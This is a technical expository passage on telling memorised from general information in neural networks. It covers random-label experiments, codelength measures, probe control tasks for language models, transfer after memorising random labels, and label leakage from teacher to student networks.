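Random labels count as general information if the same inputs appear again, as the arbitrary word pairs did in Zhang and colleagues' artificial texts. For example, a list could contain 1,000 items, each with one of ten labels drawn at random once and then kept. Every training and test example would be an item picked at random from this list.

Donoway and colleagues analyse a model of this kind. If the list has K items, and knowing an item saves Δ bits, the expected EDL after n training examples is approximately

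$$\mathbb{E}[\text{EDL}] \approx K\Delta\left[1-\left(1+\frac{n}{K}\right)e^{-n/K}\right]$$

For 1,000 items and 3.32 bits per label, this gives about 16 bits after 100 examples, 878 after 1,000 and 3,188 after 5,000. With more examples, the total approaches 3,322 bits, the full information in the list.

After 100 examples, the network has stored the labels of about 95 different items, or some 316 bits. EDL is only 16 bits because fewer than one in ten new examples will be an item the network has seen. The stored labels become general information only as the network covers more of the list. EDL is therefore zero on random labels only if there is no rule to learn and either the labels are drawn afresh for every example or the inputs never recur.

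### Labels that only look random

A set of labels can also follow an exact rule that a learner has no realistic chance of finding. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* accounts for this possibility with a measure that divides the information in data into two parts for an observer with limited computing power. *Time-bounded entropy* is the part the observer can't predict, and *epiplexity* is the structure the observer can learn.

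Epiplexity is the information in the model that gives the shortest total description of the data, among models the observer has the computing power to use. Very repetitive computer code has little epiplexity and little unpredictability. Photographs of animals have a lot of structure, from which a network can learn reusable features. The same photographs with their pixels randomly shuffled and a file of random passwords are both highly unpredictable but contain almost nothing to learn.

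For uniform random labels, the best model is a uniform guess. It takes almost no bits to describe, so epiplexity is near zero and all the information in the labels counts as entropy. Memorising a label doesn't change this, because it adds as many bits to the model's description as it saves in encoding the labels. Epiplexity excludes memorised labels without using a test set because it depends on the best model for the data, not on what a particular network stored.

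The paper's simplest estimate of epiplexity is the area under the loss curve above the final loss. On random labels, this is zero only if the network sees each example once, so that the curve stays flat. If the network trained repeatedly on the same 1,000 labels until it memorised them, and the researcher used the final training loss as the baseline, the estimate would become the prequential regret, which is 3,322 bits.

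Pseudorandom data shows why the observer's computing power matters. A pseudorandom generator is a program that turns a short seed into a long sequence of digits. It is secure if no efficient program can tell its output from truly random digits, or equivalently, if none can predict the next digit noticeably better than by guessing. Cryptographers conjecture that secure generators exist.

Suppose an experimenter uses a secure pseudorandom generator with a 128-bit seed to label the CIFAR-10 training images in order. Anyone with the seed can describe all 50,000 labels in 128 bits plus the length of a short program, but a network without the seed needs about 166,000 bits. Regret, EDL and information transfer would all be the same as with truly random labels.

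Researchers normally draw the labels for random-label experiments with a software generator, which is a short program. Blier and Ollivier's proof that random labels can't be compressed applies only to ideal random labels, so it doesn't cover generated ones. The control still works because training doesn't discover the program or its seed.

With pseudorandom labels, Kolmogorov complexity can also differ from the codelengths used to approximate it. If a network memorises 50,000 such labels, its regret is at least about 166,000 bits. But someone with the images, the seed and the training code could reproduce the labels and then the network, so the network's Kolmogorov complexity given the images may be only the length of a fairly short program.

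If the rule behind the labels is neither obvious nor as hard to find as a secure generator's, EDL depends on the learner. In Whitney and colleagues' odd-or-even task with 100-digit strings, a learner that can solve for the rule needs about 100 bits for 1,000 training labels and almost none for new ones, so its EDL is about 100 bits. A learner that can't solve for the rule guesses every time. It needs 1,000 bits for the training labels and 1 bit for each new label, so its EDL is zero, as it would be for coin tosses.

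## What do random labels show about probes of a model's representations?

Researchers who study the inside of language models also use random labels to check probes. When a language model processes a sentence, each layer produces a list of numbers for every word, called the word's representation. A probe is a small classifier that researchers train on these representations to predict some property of the word, such as whether it is a noun or a verb. The language model stays fixed. If the probe does well on new sentences, researchers usually conclude that the representations encode the property.

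But the probe could also have learned the task itself. Suppose "table" is a noun every time it occurs in the probe's training sentences. If the word can be identified from its representation, the probe can memorise that "table" is a noun and label it correctly in new sentences, even if the representations of nouns share nothing that marks them as nouns.

### A random label for every word

*Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) measures how much a probe can store in this way. Hewitt and Liang gave each word in the vocabulary the same random part-of-speech tag wherever it occurred, so "table" might be a past-tense verb in every sentence. They then trained the same kind of probe to predict these tags, which it can do only by storing a tag for each word. They call this a control task, and define selectivity as the probe's accuracy on the real task minus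 its accuracy on the control task.

A word keeps the same control label in every sentence, so a probe that has stored the label will get it right in a new sentence. If the labels were drawn afresh for each example, no probe could predict them better than chance on new data. With control labels, a probe's expected accuracy is at most the share of test words that occurred in training, plus what it gets right by chance on the rest. The stored labels therefore count as general information about new sentences, like the labels of a list whose items recur.

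Hewitt and Liang probed ELMo, a language model trained on 5.5 billion words, using English text labelled with a set of 45 tags. The table shows the percentage accuracy of four probes on ELMo's first layer above the word embeddings.

| Probe | Real tags | Control tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer, 1,000 units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| Linear, restricted to 10 dimensions | 97.0 | 64.0 | 33.0 |
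| One hidden layer, 10 units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

All four probes are almost equally accurate on the real tags, but they differ widely in how many arbitrary tags they can store. Reducing the hidden layer from 1,000 units to 10 barely lowered accuracy on the real task. Dropout, then the most popular way to restrain probes, did not reliably improve selectivity. On a second task, finding the word each word grammatically depends on, a probe with one hidden layer scored slightly higher on the control task (93.0%) than on the real one (92.3%).

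High accuracy on the random-label control task shows that a probe could have solved much of the real task by memorising each word's label, but it doesn't show that the probe did so. It may still rely on a general pattern when there is one, just as networks that can fit random labels still learn rules from real data.

Some recent papers shuffle the labels across examples instead. In *Knowing Before Answering* (2026), probes of 13 language models chose between three labels with 69% to 91% accuracy, which fell to 33% when the labels were shuffled. The paper takes this as evidence that the probes depend on meaningful labels. However, any classifier scores at chance on shuffled labels, so the result can reveal leakage but not how much the probes can store. The same is true of the shuffled control in *Refit the Probe* (2026), where accuracy stayed within 0.3 percentage points of the baseline.

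### Codelength instead of accuracy

Voita and Titov repeated the part-of-speech experiment but measured the prequential codelength of the tags. The table shows their results for a probe with two hidden layers of 1,000 units. Layer 0 contains ELMo's word embeddings, which do not depend on the rest of the sentence.

| ELMo layer | Accuracy, real tags (%) | Accuracy, control tags (%) | Codelength, real tags (thousand bits) | Codelength, control tags (thousand bits) |
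|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 93.7 | 96.3 | 173 | 302 |
| 1 | 97.5 | 91.9 | 96 | 515 |
| 2 | 97.3 | 89.4 | 115 | 717 |

At layer 0, accuracy is higher for the random tags than for the real ones, probably because a word like "love" can be a noun or a verb and the probe can't distinguish the two without context, whereas each word's random tag is fixed. Yet the random tags take far more bits to encode. With only 50 units in each hidden layer, accuracy is nearly the same on the two tasks (93.7% and 93.1%), but the real tags take 166,000 bits and the random tags 416,000.

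Codelength separates the tasks because it includes the information the probe has to learn from the labels. Suppose a text contains 40,000 different words, and each is given a random tag that takes 4 bits to encode. The tag then takes 4 bits on average the first time each word appears, however good the probe is, so the code can't be shorter than 160,000 bits on average. With real tags, the probe can often guess a new word's tag from similar words.

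Voita and Titov also used a variational code, in which Alice sends the probe's weights along with the labels. She sends a probability distribution for each weight instead of an exact value, so weights that can vary without harming the predictions cost little. The codelength is

$$L^{\text{var}} = \mathrm{KL}(\beta\parallel\alpha) + \mathbb{E}_{\theta\sim\beta}\left[L_\theta\right]$$

where α is the distribution of weights that Alice and Bob agreed on beforehand, β is the one after training, and L_θ is the codelength of all the labels under a probe with weights θ. The first term is the cost of the probe, and the second is the cost of the labels. At layer 0 the totals were 163,000 bits for the real tags and 267,000 for the control, close to the prequential figures. Training this code also removes units that are not worth their cost. Of 1,000 units in each hidden layer, the probe for real tags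 kept 33 and 49, and the probe for control tags kept 214 and 137.

To test stability, Voita and Titov tried ten probes, with one or two hidden layers of 50 to 1,000 units each. At layer 0, eight of the ten were more accurate on the control than on the real tags, but the real tags always had the shorter code. Their prequential codelength ranged only from 163,000 to 173,000 bits, while the control's ranged from 275,000 to 438,000. The ranking of the two tasks by codelength is therefore stable, but the gap between them depends on the probe.

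Codelength doesn't settle which layer best represents parts of speech. The real tags have the shortest code at layer 1, but the gap between the codelengths for real tags and control labels is larger at layer 2 (602,000 bits, against 419,000 at layer 1). Hewitt and Liang found the same conflict with accuracy: with a linear probe, layer 1 was 0.6 points more accurate than layer 2, but its selectivity was 5.4 points lower. They suggest that word identity is easier to read from layer 1, which helps a probe on both tasks. Whether to subtract that help depends on whether the aim is to measure how well the layer supports tagging or how it represents grammar.

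### Is it a problem if the probe learns the task?

Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, reject the distinction between a representation that encodes a property and a probe that learns the task. They define the aim of probing as estimating I(T;R), the mutual information between the tags T and the representations R. With H(T) for the uncertainty about a tag before seeing R, any probe gives a lower bound:

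$$I(T;R) \ge H(T) - \text{loss}$$

For English, the entropy of the tags, H(T), was 3.61 bits, and a probe of BERT, another language model, had a loss of 0.23 bits. The representations therefore contain at least 3.38 bits of information about each tag. A better probe gives a tighter bound, so by this argument researchers should use the best probe available, however complex.

The argument also implies that if every word in every context has a unique representation, a perfect probe would reveal facts about language but nothing about the model. The representations of a sentence would contain exactly as much information about its tags as the sentence does, because processing can't add information and the sentence could in principle be recovered from the representations. Pimentel and colleagues acknowledge that representations can still differ in how easily a probe can extract a property, and call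 for a rigorous measure of this. Codelength is one candidate, because it depends on how many examples or how large a probe the task needs.

They object to control tasks for two further reasons. First, fixing one tag per word removes the ambiguity that makes real tagging depend on context, so the best solution is a lookup table that guesses the most common tag for unknown words. Second, selectivity penalises memorisation, although people also have to memorise words to know a language.

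Their alternative keeps the real tags and replaces the representation with one that depends only on the word. The drop in loss from using the full representation instead then estimates what context adds. Compared with fastText word embeddings, BERT reduced the loss on part-of-speech tags in only five of eleven languages, by at most 9% of H(T). Several of the other differences were negative. The true quantity cannot be negative, so these results show how much the estimates depend on training the probes well.

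*Conditional probing* (2021) refines this comparison by giving one probe only the baseline and the other both the baseline and the representation. Suppose the baseline is word identity and saves 1 bit, the representation saves a different bit, and the two together save 2 bits. Subtracting the baseline's saving from the representation's gives zero, but the conditional comparison correctly gives 1 bit of new information.

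Zhu and Rudzicz (2020), in *An information theoretic view on selecting linguistic probes*, defend the original distinction by writing out the probe's loss:

$$\text{loss} = H(T) - I(T;R) + \mathrm{KL}(p\parallel q)$$

The last term is the number of bits wasted because the probe's probabilities q differ from the true ones p. A low loss can therefore come from an informative representation or from a probe that has learned the task well. This answers the claim that the two don't differ, but it doesn't show that a well-trained probe is undesirable.

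They also argue that control tasks and Pimentel and colleagues' alternative are equivalent ways to choose a probe. The derivation assumes that control labels are independent of the representation. In Hewitt and Liang's task, the labels depend on it, because the representation identifies the word, which determines the label. If they were independent, the probes couldn't have reached 71% to 93% accuracy. When the representation identifies every word, no uncertainty about the control label remains, so the control loss consists entirely of the last term, the probe's failure to learn the assignment.

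The experimental support for equivalence is also weak. Across more than 10,000 probe settings, the rank correlation between the two criteria was 0.16 for English, 0.09 for French and 0.14 for Spanish, where 1 would mean identical rankings. Zhu and Rudzicz describe this as high agreement because switching between accuracy and loss within one criterion gave similarly low correlations. The review *Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021) accepts the equivalence, but such low correlations suggest that the two criteria would often select different probes.

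Control accuracy also depends on the model being probed. *Probing via Prompting* (Li, Cotterell and Sachan, 2022) ran a control task on GPT-2 and on a copy with random weights. A probe with hidden layers scored 69.6% on the trained model and 45.7% on the random one. A trained prefix that prompts GPT-2 itself to produce the tag scored 74.5% and 7.7%. Prompting had the worst selectivity of the three methods tested on the trained model. Yet on the random model it learned the real tags least well, at 13.1% against 47.9% for the probe with hidden layers, which suggests that it adds the least knowledge. So the control measures how well a particular probe can store arbitrary labels for words, given how easily the representation lets the probe tell words apart.

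### Controls on newer language models

*Model Internal Sleuthing* (Li and Subramani, 2025) applied control tasks to 25 models, from BERT to Llama 3.1 8B. Probes for inflection, such as plural or past tense, had selectivity of about 0.4 to 0.6 on a scale where perfect accuracy is 1. Linear probes were generally more selective than probes with a hidden layer, as Hewitt and Liang had found on ELMo. For a word's base form, such as "walk" for "walked", accuracy in early layers was between 0.8 and 1, but selectivity was close to zero.

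Li and Subramani attribute the high accuracy on base forms mostly to surface correlations. But a word nearly always determines its base form, so even the real task is close to memorising a lookup table. We should therefore expect low selectivity even if the model represents base forms well. Selectivity is more informative for a property like inflection, where many words share a label and a probe can learn a general pattern instead of a separate entry for each word.

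Researchers have to adapt the control when the likely shortcut isn't word identity. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) probes representations from step-by-step reasoning to separate states that it classes as recovering from those it classes as failed. A probe could exploit position, because success is more common at some positions in the chain. One control therefore gives every state at a position the same random label, and another shuffles the real labels within each position, which preserves that position's success rate. All 50 probes beat the second control, so position alone can't explain their results. The average lead was about 0.28 on Llama 3.1 8B and 0.26 on Qwen 2.5 7B, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect separation.

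*From Early Encoding to Late Suppression* (2026), a study of how models count characters, argues that control tasks do not apply when the test words never occur in training. Testing on new words does prevent the probe from succeeding by memorising labels. But the probe, rather than the model, could still be computing the count, by learning to add up information about individual letters.

### Does the model use the property?

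A control task compares two probes on the same fixed representations and doesn't involve the model's output, so even high selectivity doesn't show whether the model uses the probed property. Belinkov describes an experiment by Ravichander and colleagues in which every training example had the same value of some property, so the property couldn't help with the task. Probes could still learn to predict it from the trained model's representations.

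Testing whether a model uses a property requires changing its representations and observing what the model does. Belinkov reports that Giulianelli and colleagues used a probe for subject–verb agreement to adjust a language model's representations, and the model then did better on sentences that test agreement. Elazar and colleagues repeatedly trained linear probes and removed the directions the probes relied on. Removing a property that probes could predict well did not always do much harm to the model's word predictions. The full title of *Refit the Probe* warns that removing a single direction is not a test of necessity, since a newly trained probe may find the property elsewhere.

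Wang, Mallinar and colleagues (2026), in *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss*, combine the random-label control with a measurement on the model itself. They calculate how strongly a language model's loss responds to small changes along the directions a probe uses, then subtract the same quantity for a control probe. In the 1-billion-parameter Pythia model, the difference was positive in 90% of measurements after the first 32 training steps. It first peaked before the probe's selectivity rose fastest for 9 of 12 properties in that model and 11 of 12 in the 410-million-parameter version. This measurement links the probe's directions to the model's predictions more closely than selectivity can, but sensitivity to a small change along a direction doesn't prove that the model uses that direction to represent the property.

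## What can pass from a network that has memorised random labels?

Information transfer is always measured on a particular task. When it is near zero on new random labels, training has not helped the network predict those labels, but this task has nothing to learn. The result therefore does not establish Zhang and colleagues' broader conclusion that the network contains no generalisable information. A network that has memorised random labels has also processed thousands of real images, and its weights have changed in ways that could make later training easier. It has also stored the labels, which another network can recover under some conditions.

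### Features of the images

Maennel, Alabdulmohsin and colleagues (2020), in *What Do Neural Networks Learn When Trained With Random Labels?*, pretrained VGG16, a deep convolutional network, on 20,000 CIFAR-10 images with random labels. They then gave it a fresh final layer and trained it on 25,000 other CIFAR-10 images, using true labels in some runs and new random labels in others. The pretrained network learned both kinds of label faster than a network that started from random weights under one group of settings, and more slowly under another.

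| Pretraining setting | Later training faster | Later training slower |
|---|---|---|
| Size of initial weights (standard = 1) | 0.526 | 0.612 |
| Learning rate | 0.01 | 0.009 |
| Number of random classes | 5 | 50 |
| Passes through the 20,000 images | 120 | 80 |

All four settings differ, so the comparison doesn't show which of them matters. "Faster" also refers only to training. With true labels, final test accuracy was lower after pretraining in both cases.

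In an earlier experiment, reported in *Leveraging Random Label Memorization for Unsupervised Pre-Training*, Pondenkandath, Alberti and colleagues (2018) pretrained a network on randomly labelled videos, then trained it to recognise human actions in other, correctly labelled videos. Pretraining raised accuracy from 35.0% to 40.2% on the Kinetics dataset, and by 1.7 and 0.8 percentage points on two smaller ones. Pretraining with correct labels raised accuracy on Kinetics to 69.8%, so random labels provided about a seventh of that gain, although they covered only 40% of the pretraining videos.

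Maennel and colleagues point out that larger weights could explain the speed-up in comparisons like this. Training with cross-entropy loss tends to enlarge a network's weights, which can act like a higher learning rate in the next round of training. They therefore scaled the weights in each layer of VGG16 back to their original overall size after pretraining, and the speed-up remained.

Their own explanation concerns the first layer. Each of its filters covers a patch of 3 × 3 pixels in three colours, or 27 numbers. In photographs these numbers tend to rise and fall together, so patches vary much more in overall brightness than in, say, a fine chequered pattern. Each of these patterns is a direction in the 27-dimensional space of patches, and the covariance matrix of the patches gives how strongly they vary in each direction. A filter's initial weights favour no direction. After training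 on random labels, the filters as a group vary along nearly the same principal directions as the patches, which Maennel and colleagues call alignment.

Maennel and colleagues prove this for the idealised case of Gaussian inputs with mean zero. The proof relies on symmetry. Neither the initial weights nor the random labels favour any direction, so only the covariance of the inputs can make training favour one. The result therefore doesn't depend on the architecture, the learning rate or the number of random classes. Photographs aren't Gaussian, but they also found close alignment on CIFAR-10, with both true and random labels.

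To test whether alignment causes the speed-up, they replaced a small network's trained filters with random ones drawn from a distribution with the same covariance. This recovered almost all of the gain, so the benefit came from a statistical summary of image patches rather than any particular filter. They then constructed filters for a network with three convolutional layers directly from the images, without training on random labels. The table gives this network's test accuracy on true CIFAR-10 labels.

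| Layers with constructed filters | After 100 training steps (%) | After 1,000 training steps (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 31 | 53 |
| First | 33 | 55 |
| First and second | 37 | 56 |
| All three | 40 | 56 |

Constructing all three layers worked as well as copying them from a network that had memorised random labels. The constructed filters were made without labels, so this is strong evidence that, in this small network, the copied layers transferred information about the images rather than the labels.

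Maennel and colleagues attribute the slower training to the later layers. Units in these networks output zero whenever their input is negative. In the slower run, many units in the later layers began to output zero for almost every image as soon as the new task started, which left the network with less usable capacity. Wider layers reduced the harm.

Across roughly 3,000 trained models, the researchers report that pretraining on random labels very often sped up later training and rarely slowed it. This overall count is weaker evidence than the controlled experiments. In one of the two sets of ImageNet runs, only the 18-layer residual networks benefited, and those were the ones whose weights the researchers had not shrunk back to their original size.

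A network with useful statistics in its first layer may not have useful features in its last layer. *The Curious Case of Benign Memorization* tests the final features by assigning each test image the most common true label among its 20 nearest neighbours. For an 18-layer network on CIFAR-10, this gave 40.6% accuracy with untrained weights but only 12.4% after the network had memorised random labels. The earliest layers kept most of their initial accuracy, and deeper layers lost more.

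The result reversed when the researchers varied the images during training by cropping, flipping, recolouring and blending them. The network still memorised every random label, but nearest-neighbour accuracy rose to 76.2%. Many versions of a picture now shared one random label, so the network had to learn which changes to ignore, which also helps it recognise real objects. Such a network could have high information transfer to true labels but none to new random ones.

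### What the measure would report on true labels

Maennel and colleagues measure how quickly a network fits a fixed set of images, whereas codelength depends on how well it predicts the next labels after seeing a given number of them. With true labels in the coding set, faster training therefore saves bits only if it improves those predictions. If both runs train on each block until the validation loss stops improving, a network that reaches that point in half the steps but predicts no better saves no bits. If each block allows only a few steps, the faster network predicts better and saves bits. In the experiment with constructed filters, the lead in test accuracy fell from 9 points after 100 steps to 3 after 1,000.

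The final layer also matters. In the made-up example below, a network that has memorised random labels starts overconfident, then benefits from better features, and ends slightly worse than the network that started untrained.

| True labels encoded | Untrained start, bits per label | Random-label start, bits per label | Bits saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–500 | 3.32 | 5.00 | −840 |
| 501–2,000 | 2.20 | 2.00 | 300 |
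| 2,001–5,000 | 1.60 | 1.65 | −150 |
| Total bits | 9,760 | 10,450 | −690 |

If the researcher gave the pretrained network a fresh final layer that predicted uniformly, the first block would take the same number of bits to encode in both runs, and the transfer would be +150 bits. Encoding the first block with a uniform code, as in Zhang and colleagues' published formula, would have the same effect. The network's features are the same with or without the fresh layer, so a negative total wouldn't show that they were useless.

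### Faster memorising of other random labels

Memorising one set of random labels can make it easier to memorise another. *Measuring the Intrinsic Dimension of Objective Landscapes (2018)* gave an early hint of this. The paper estimates how many adjustable numbers a network needs for a task. It controls all the weights through a smaller set of numbers, each of which moves the weights in a fixed random direction, and enlarges the set until the network reaches 90% accuracy.

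On MNIST with true labels, a network with five hidden layers needed 750 numbers. With shuffled labels, it needed 90,000 numbers to memorise 5,000 labels, 130,000 for 25,000 labels and 190,000 for 50,000. That is a fall from 18 numbers per label to 3.8. The totals roughly fit a fixed 80,000 numbers plus a little over two for each label. The paper tentatively suggests that the network builds machinery for memorising that it can use for every label. Pondenkandath and colleagues tested this idea by reshuffling the labels during training, and their network memorised each later set much faster than the first.

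Yu and Guth (2026), in *Localizing Transfer Between Memorization Tasks*, measured the size of this effect for a seven-layer convolutional network on CIFAR-10. They saved copies of a network as it trained on one set of random labels, then trained each copy on another random labelling of the same images. With random labels, training accuracy follows an S-shaped curve, and they used the curve's midpoint as the time needed to memorise. After a warm-up of about five epochs (full passes through the data), each further epoch of pretraining shortened later training by about one epoch, for all four pretraining labellings they tried.

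Pretraining helped even when the network later trained on different images. When Yu and Guth pretrained on one half of the dataset and then trained on the other half, each epoch of pretraining saved slightly more than one epoch of later training. Pretraining on random pixels instead of photographs also brought a large saving within the first few epochs, and for a while each of those epochs saved more than one epoch of later training. The saving then levelled off and shrank slightly.

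Changing the labels after every epoch of pretraining gave the same image conflicting labels and removed the benefit. The network then took longer to memorise the later labels than one trained from scratch. But when Yu and Guth kept the random-pixel task and drew new images for every epoch, a smaller benefit remained. No image appeared twice and training accuracy stayed at chance, so pretraining can speed up later memorising even if the network memorises nothing during pretraining.

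Pretraining on text may have a similar effect on images. *Language-Pretraining-Induced Bias (2026)* reports that a pretrained network reached 93.9% training accuracy on entirely random CIFAR-10 labels, compared with 34.2% for one trained from scratch. Because the labels followed no rule, these figures show only that the pretrained network fitted them more easily, although the paper describes the result as better structured learning.

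### Which weights make later training faster

Yu and Guth found the source of the saving by resetting parts of the pretrained network to their initial values before the second round of training. The table shows how much each type of weight grew in size during pretraining.

| Weights | After 45 epochs on random labels | After 15 epochs on random pixels |
|---|---|---|
| Last layer | × 23.70 | × 14.40 |
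| Convolutional layers | × 1.14 | × 1.19 |
| Batch normalisation | × 1.05 | × 1.01 |

Keeping only the last layer or only the convolutional layers preserved a substantial saving. Batch normalisation, which rescales the signals between layers, contributed almost nothing on its own. When Yu and Guth kept the last layer's pattern of weights but shrank the weights to their original overall size, that layer's share of the saving disappeared. The last layer had helped only because larger weights produce larger updates at a fixed learning rate. A researcher could get the same benefit by multiplying the initial weights by a constant.

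Shrinking the convolutional weights made almost no difference after pretraining on random labels, so their share of the saving depends on their structure. Covariance is again part of that structure. Yu and Guth found that some of the saving survived when they kept only the covariance of these weights, and none survived when they replaced only the covariance. But the saving from covariance alone stopped growing early in pretraining, while the saving from the complete convolutional weights kept growing.

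The random-pixel result is hard to reconcile with Maennel and colleagues' explanation. Random pixels vary almost equally in every direction, so alignment with them would give the first layer no preferred direction and no information about photographs. Alignment may still explain much of the gain when both tasks use the same kind of image. Yu and Guth tested only one architecture and one set of photographs, so the one-to-one ratio between epochs may not hold elsewhere.

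Random labels can also speed up the learning of a real rule. *Less Data, Faster Training* (Liu, Goel and colleagues, 2026) studied artificial tasks such as sparse parity, which is Whitney and colleagues' odd-or-even task in another notation. Training first on a small dataset sped up learning about as much with random labels as with correct ones. Liu and colleagues attribute this to how the layers grow relative to one another, because choosing better initial sizes or learning rates for each layer removed much of the advantage.

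This makes positive transfer on true labels harder to interpret. Suppose each block allows a limited number of steps, and only the pretrained network learns the parity rule in time. It would encode the remaining labels in almost no bits, while the other network would need about one bit per label. The transfer could be thousands of bits even though pretraining had provided no information about which digits mattered.

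### Why faster memorising saves no bits on new random labels

A network that memorises quickly can take fewer passes to fit the labels Alice has already sent, but it has no more information about the labels in the next block than a network that memorises slowly.

Fast memorising can make the code longer. Suppose each network trains for ten passes before each new block. The pretrained network memorises all the earlier labels and becomes overconfident, so each new label takes 5 bits to encode. With the network that started untrained, each new label takes only 3.4 bits, because that network has barely begun to memorise. Over 4,500 labels, the transfer is −7,200 bits, although the pretrained network memorises much faster, which is what Yu and Guth measure. To detect this gain in speed, researchers have to record training time as well as codelength. Maennel and colleagues, for instance, use the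 area under the curve of accuracy during training.

### When the coding set contains memorised labels

If the coding set overlaps the training set, memorised labels count as transfer. For example, a coding set might contain eight images with random labels in ten classes, where two of the images were also in the training set. An untrained network that guesses uniformly needs 8 × 3.32 = 26.6 bits to encode the labels. If the trained network gives each of the two memorised labels a probability of 0.9, they take 0.15 bits each. If it guesses uniformly on the other six, it needs 20.2 bits in total, and the measured transfer is 6.3 bits. If all eight images were from the training set, the transfer would be 25.4 bits.

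Information transfer excludes memorised labels only because it is measured on fresh examples. If the coding set is the whole training set, information transfer becomes almost the same as prequential regret. The first term is then the prequential codelength of the training labels. The second is their codelength starting from a network that already fits them, which is close to their codelength under the finished network.

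For a single network, a researcher can check for overlap by comparing two lists of images. The check is harder when a network has learned from another network's predictions.

### Labels that pass from a teacher to a student

In distillation, a student network trains on a teacher network's output probabilities, called soft labels, instead of on the class labels alone. Behrens and Zdeborová (2025), in *Dataset Distillation for Memorized Data*, asked whether a student can learn labels that its teacher memorised but the student never saw. They trained a teacher to fit random labels, then divided its training examples into two parts. They trained the student on the teacher's soft labels for one part and tested it on the random labels of the other.

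In the simplest example, the inputs were points on a plane, each randomly assigned to one of three classes, and students trained on 60% of the points. Students trained on class labels got about 30% of the held-out labels right, which is roughly chance, while those trained on soft labels got about 50%. In a similar example with 20 classes, students got about 6% right with class labels and 66% with soft labels.

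Logistic regression shows how a student can recover memorised labels that it was not trained on. Suppose the teacher has 1,000 weights and chooses between two classes by the sign of a weighted sum of 1,000 input values. It can memorise almost 2,000 random labels. Suppose it memorises 1,500, and the student receives the exact weighted sums for 1,200 of those examples. Each sum gives one linear equation for the weights, so 1,000 independent equations determine them all. The student can then copy the teacher exactly and reproduce the other 300 labels. The class labels alone would give it only the sign of each sum.

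To recover every label it hasn't seen, the student must see more than half of the examples, because the teacher can memorise at most about two examples per weight and the student needs at least one per weight. In an experiment with 1,600 weights, students that saw 80% of the examples recovered at least 99% of the remaining labels once the teacher had memorised about 2,000 examples. With fewer examples, they recovered only some of the labels.

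Larger models also leaked labels. With 100 classes, some students with one hidden layer of 500 units reached 100% accuracy on the held-out labels. Behrens and Zdeborová also trained GPT-2, an early language model, on 6,000 sequences of three random numbers, each assigned one of 1,000 random classes. Students of the same design got 21.3% of the held-out labels right after seeing 20% of the examples, 52.4% after seeing half and 65.2% after seeing 80%, compared with 0.1% expected by chance.

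How much leaks depends on how much detail the soft labels contain. A setting called temperature controls how evenly the teacher spreads probability over the classes. At very low temperatures almost all of it goes to one class, so the student receives little more than the class label, and at very high temperatures the probabilities become uniform. The small probabilities matter, since in one case where a student would otherwise have matched its teacher, replacing only the smallest of 100 probabilities with zero sharply reduced its accuracy on held-out labels.

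Memorised answers can also leak when the data follows a rule. Behrens and Zdeborová trained a teacher on addition modulo 113 and stopped before it had learned the rule. At a high temperature, the teacher's soft labels carried enough detail for students to reproduce its memorised answers to training examples that they had not seen. The same detail kept the students from learning the rule, and they did no better than the teacher on new sums. At a low temperature, students with enough examples could learn the rule.

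These results create a problem for measuring information transfer in a student. Suppose the coding set consists of the 1,200 sequences that the GPT-2 student didn't see in the 80% condition. This set meets the usual requirement of not overlapping with the student's training set. A uniform code needs 9.97 bits per label. A code that gives the student's guess a probability of 0.652, and spreads the rest evenly over the other classes, needs about 4.4. Over the whole set, the second code saves about 6,700 bits, even though the labels follow no rule. On random labels drawn after the teacher had finished training, the same student's guesses would give no saving.

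The coding set must therefore be new to both the teacher and the student. Teacher–student estimates of epiplexity need the same care, since a teacher that has memorised its labels may pass some of them on as apparent structure. Behrens and Zdeborová's experiments show that such leakage is possible. They don't show how common it is, because they used artificial data and mostly small models, and the teacher and student usually had the same design.

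Lu, Patterson and colleagues (2026), in *Leaky Students*, found a related leak in language models. In the method they studied, the student writes its own text and learns to match the probabilities that the teacher gives to each next token. The teacher may have access to private records that the student never receives. Lu and colleagues could tell whether the teacher had access to a particular record by sampling new text from the student and comparing the student's probabilities with those of reference models trained without that record. The student's loss on a fixed reference answer often gave little sign of the leak. That loss is the answer's codelength, so a student may have picked up something about its teacher's private data even if the codelength shows no saving.

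## Can memorised and general information be told apart on real data?

When labels are purely random, everything a network stores about them is memorised. Real training sets can combine general rules with oddities and errors. A collection of animal photographs may include a single picture of a hairless cat or a fox labelled as a dog, and the same weights have to fit these as well as the rules that apply to new pictures. To separate memorised from general information, some researchers deliberately mislabel examples, so that they know which labels follow no rule. Others compare the network with a second model that represents general knowledge.

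### Planted errors and an information budget

Baygorrea and Gomes (2026), in *An Information Budget for Label-Noise Memorization, and What Statistical Complexity Tracks*, planted errors in MNIST and trained a perceptron with two hidden layers for 200 epochs. In most runs, they replaced a fixed share of the training labels with a wrong class drawn at random. Each image then has a true class Y and a training label Ỹ, which differ only if the label is one of the planted errors. The prediction Ŷ is a class drawn from the network's output probabilities. The information that the predictions carry about the images X splits exactly into three parts:

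$$I(X;\hat Y)=\underbrace{I(\hat Y;Y)}_{\text{signal}}+\underbrace{I(\hat Y;\tilde Y\mid Y)}_{\text{memorisation}}+\underbrace{I(\hat Y;X\mid Y,\tilde Y)}_{\text{heterogeneity}}$$

The signal term is what the prediction reveals about the true class. The memorisation term is what it reveals about the training label once the true class is known. The heterogeneity term covers any remaining differences between images with the same true class and training label.

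If 40% of the labels are wrong, a network that always predicted the true class would have 3.32 bits of signal per image and no memorisation, while one that reproduced every training label would have 1.08 bits of signal and 2.24 bits of memorisation. The totals are equal, so only the split distinguishes the two networks. Baygorrea and Gomes measured 1.08 bits of signal and 2.08 bits of memorisation after 200 epochs. Accuracy on test images, judged by their true classes, had peaked at 96.5% around the fifth epoch and then fallen to 65.9%. The network had learned the digits first and the errors later, the same order that Arpit and colleagues found.

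The memorisation term on the training images alone can't distinguish a network that stored each wrong label from one that found a pattern in the errors that also holds for new images. Baygorrea and Gomes therefore also calculate the term on test images. They draw the noisy labels for these images by the same procedure, but after training, so the network can't have stored them. The term reached 0.86 to 0.94 of its maximum on the training images and only 0.014 to 0.031 on the test images.

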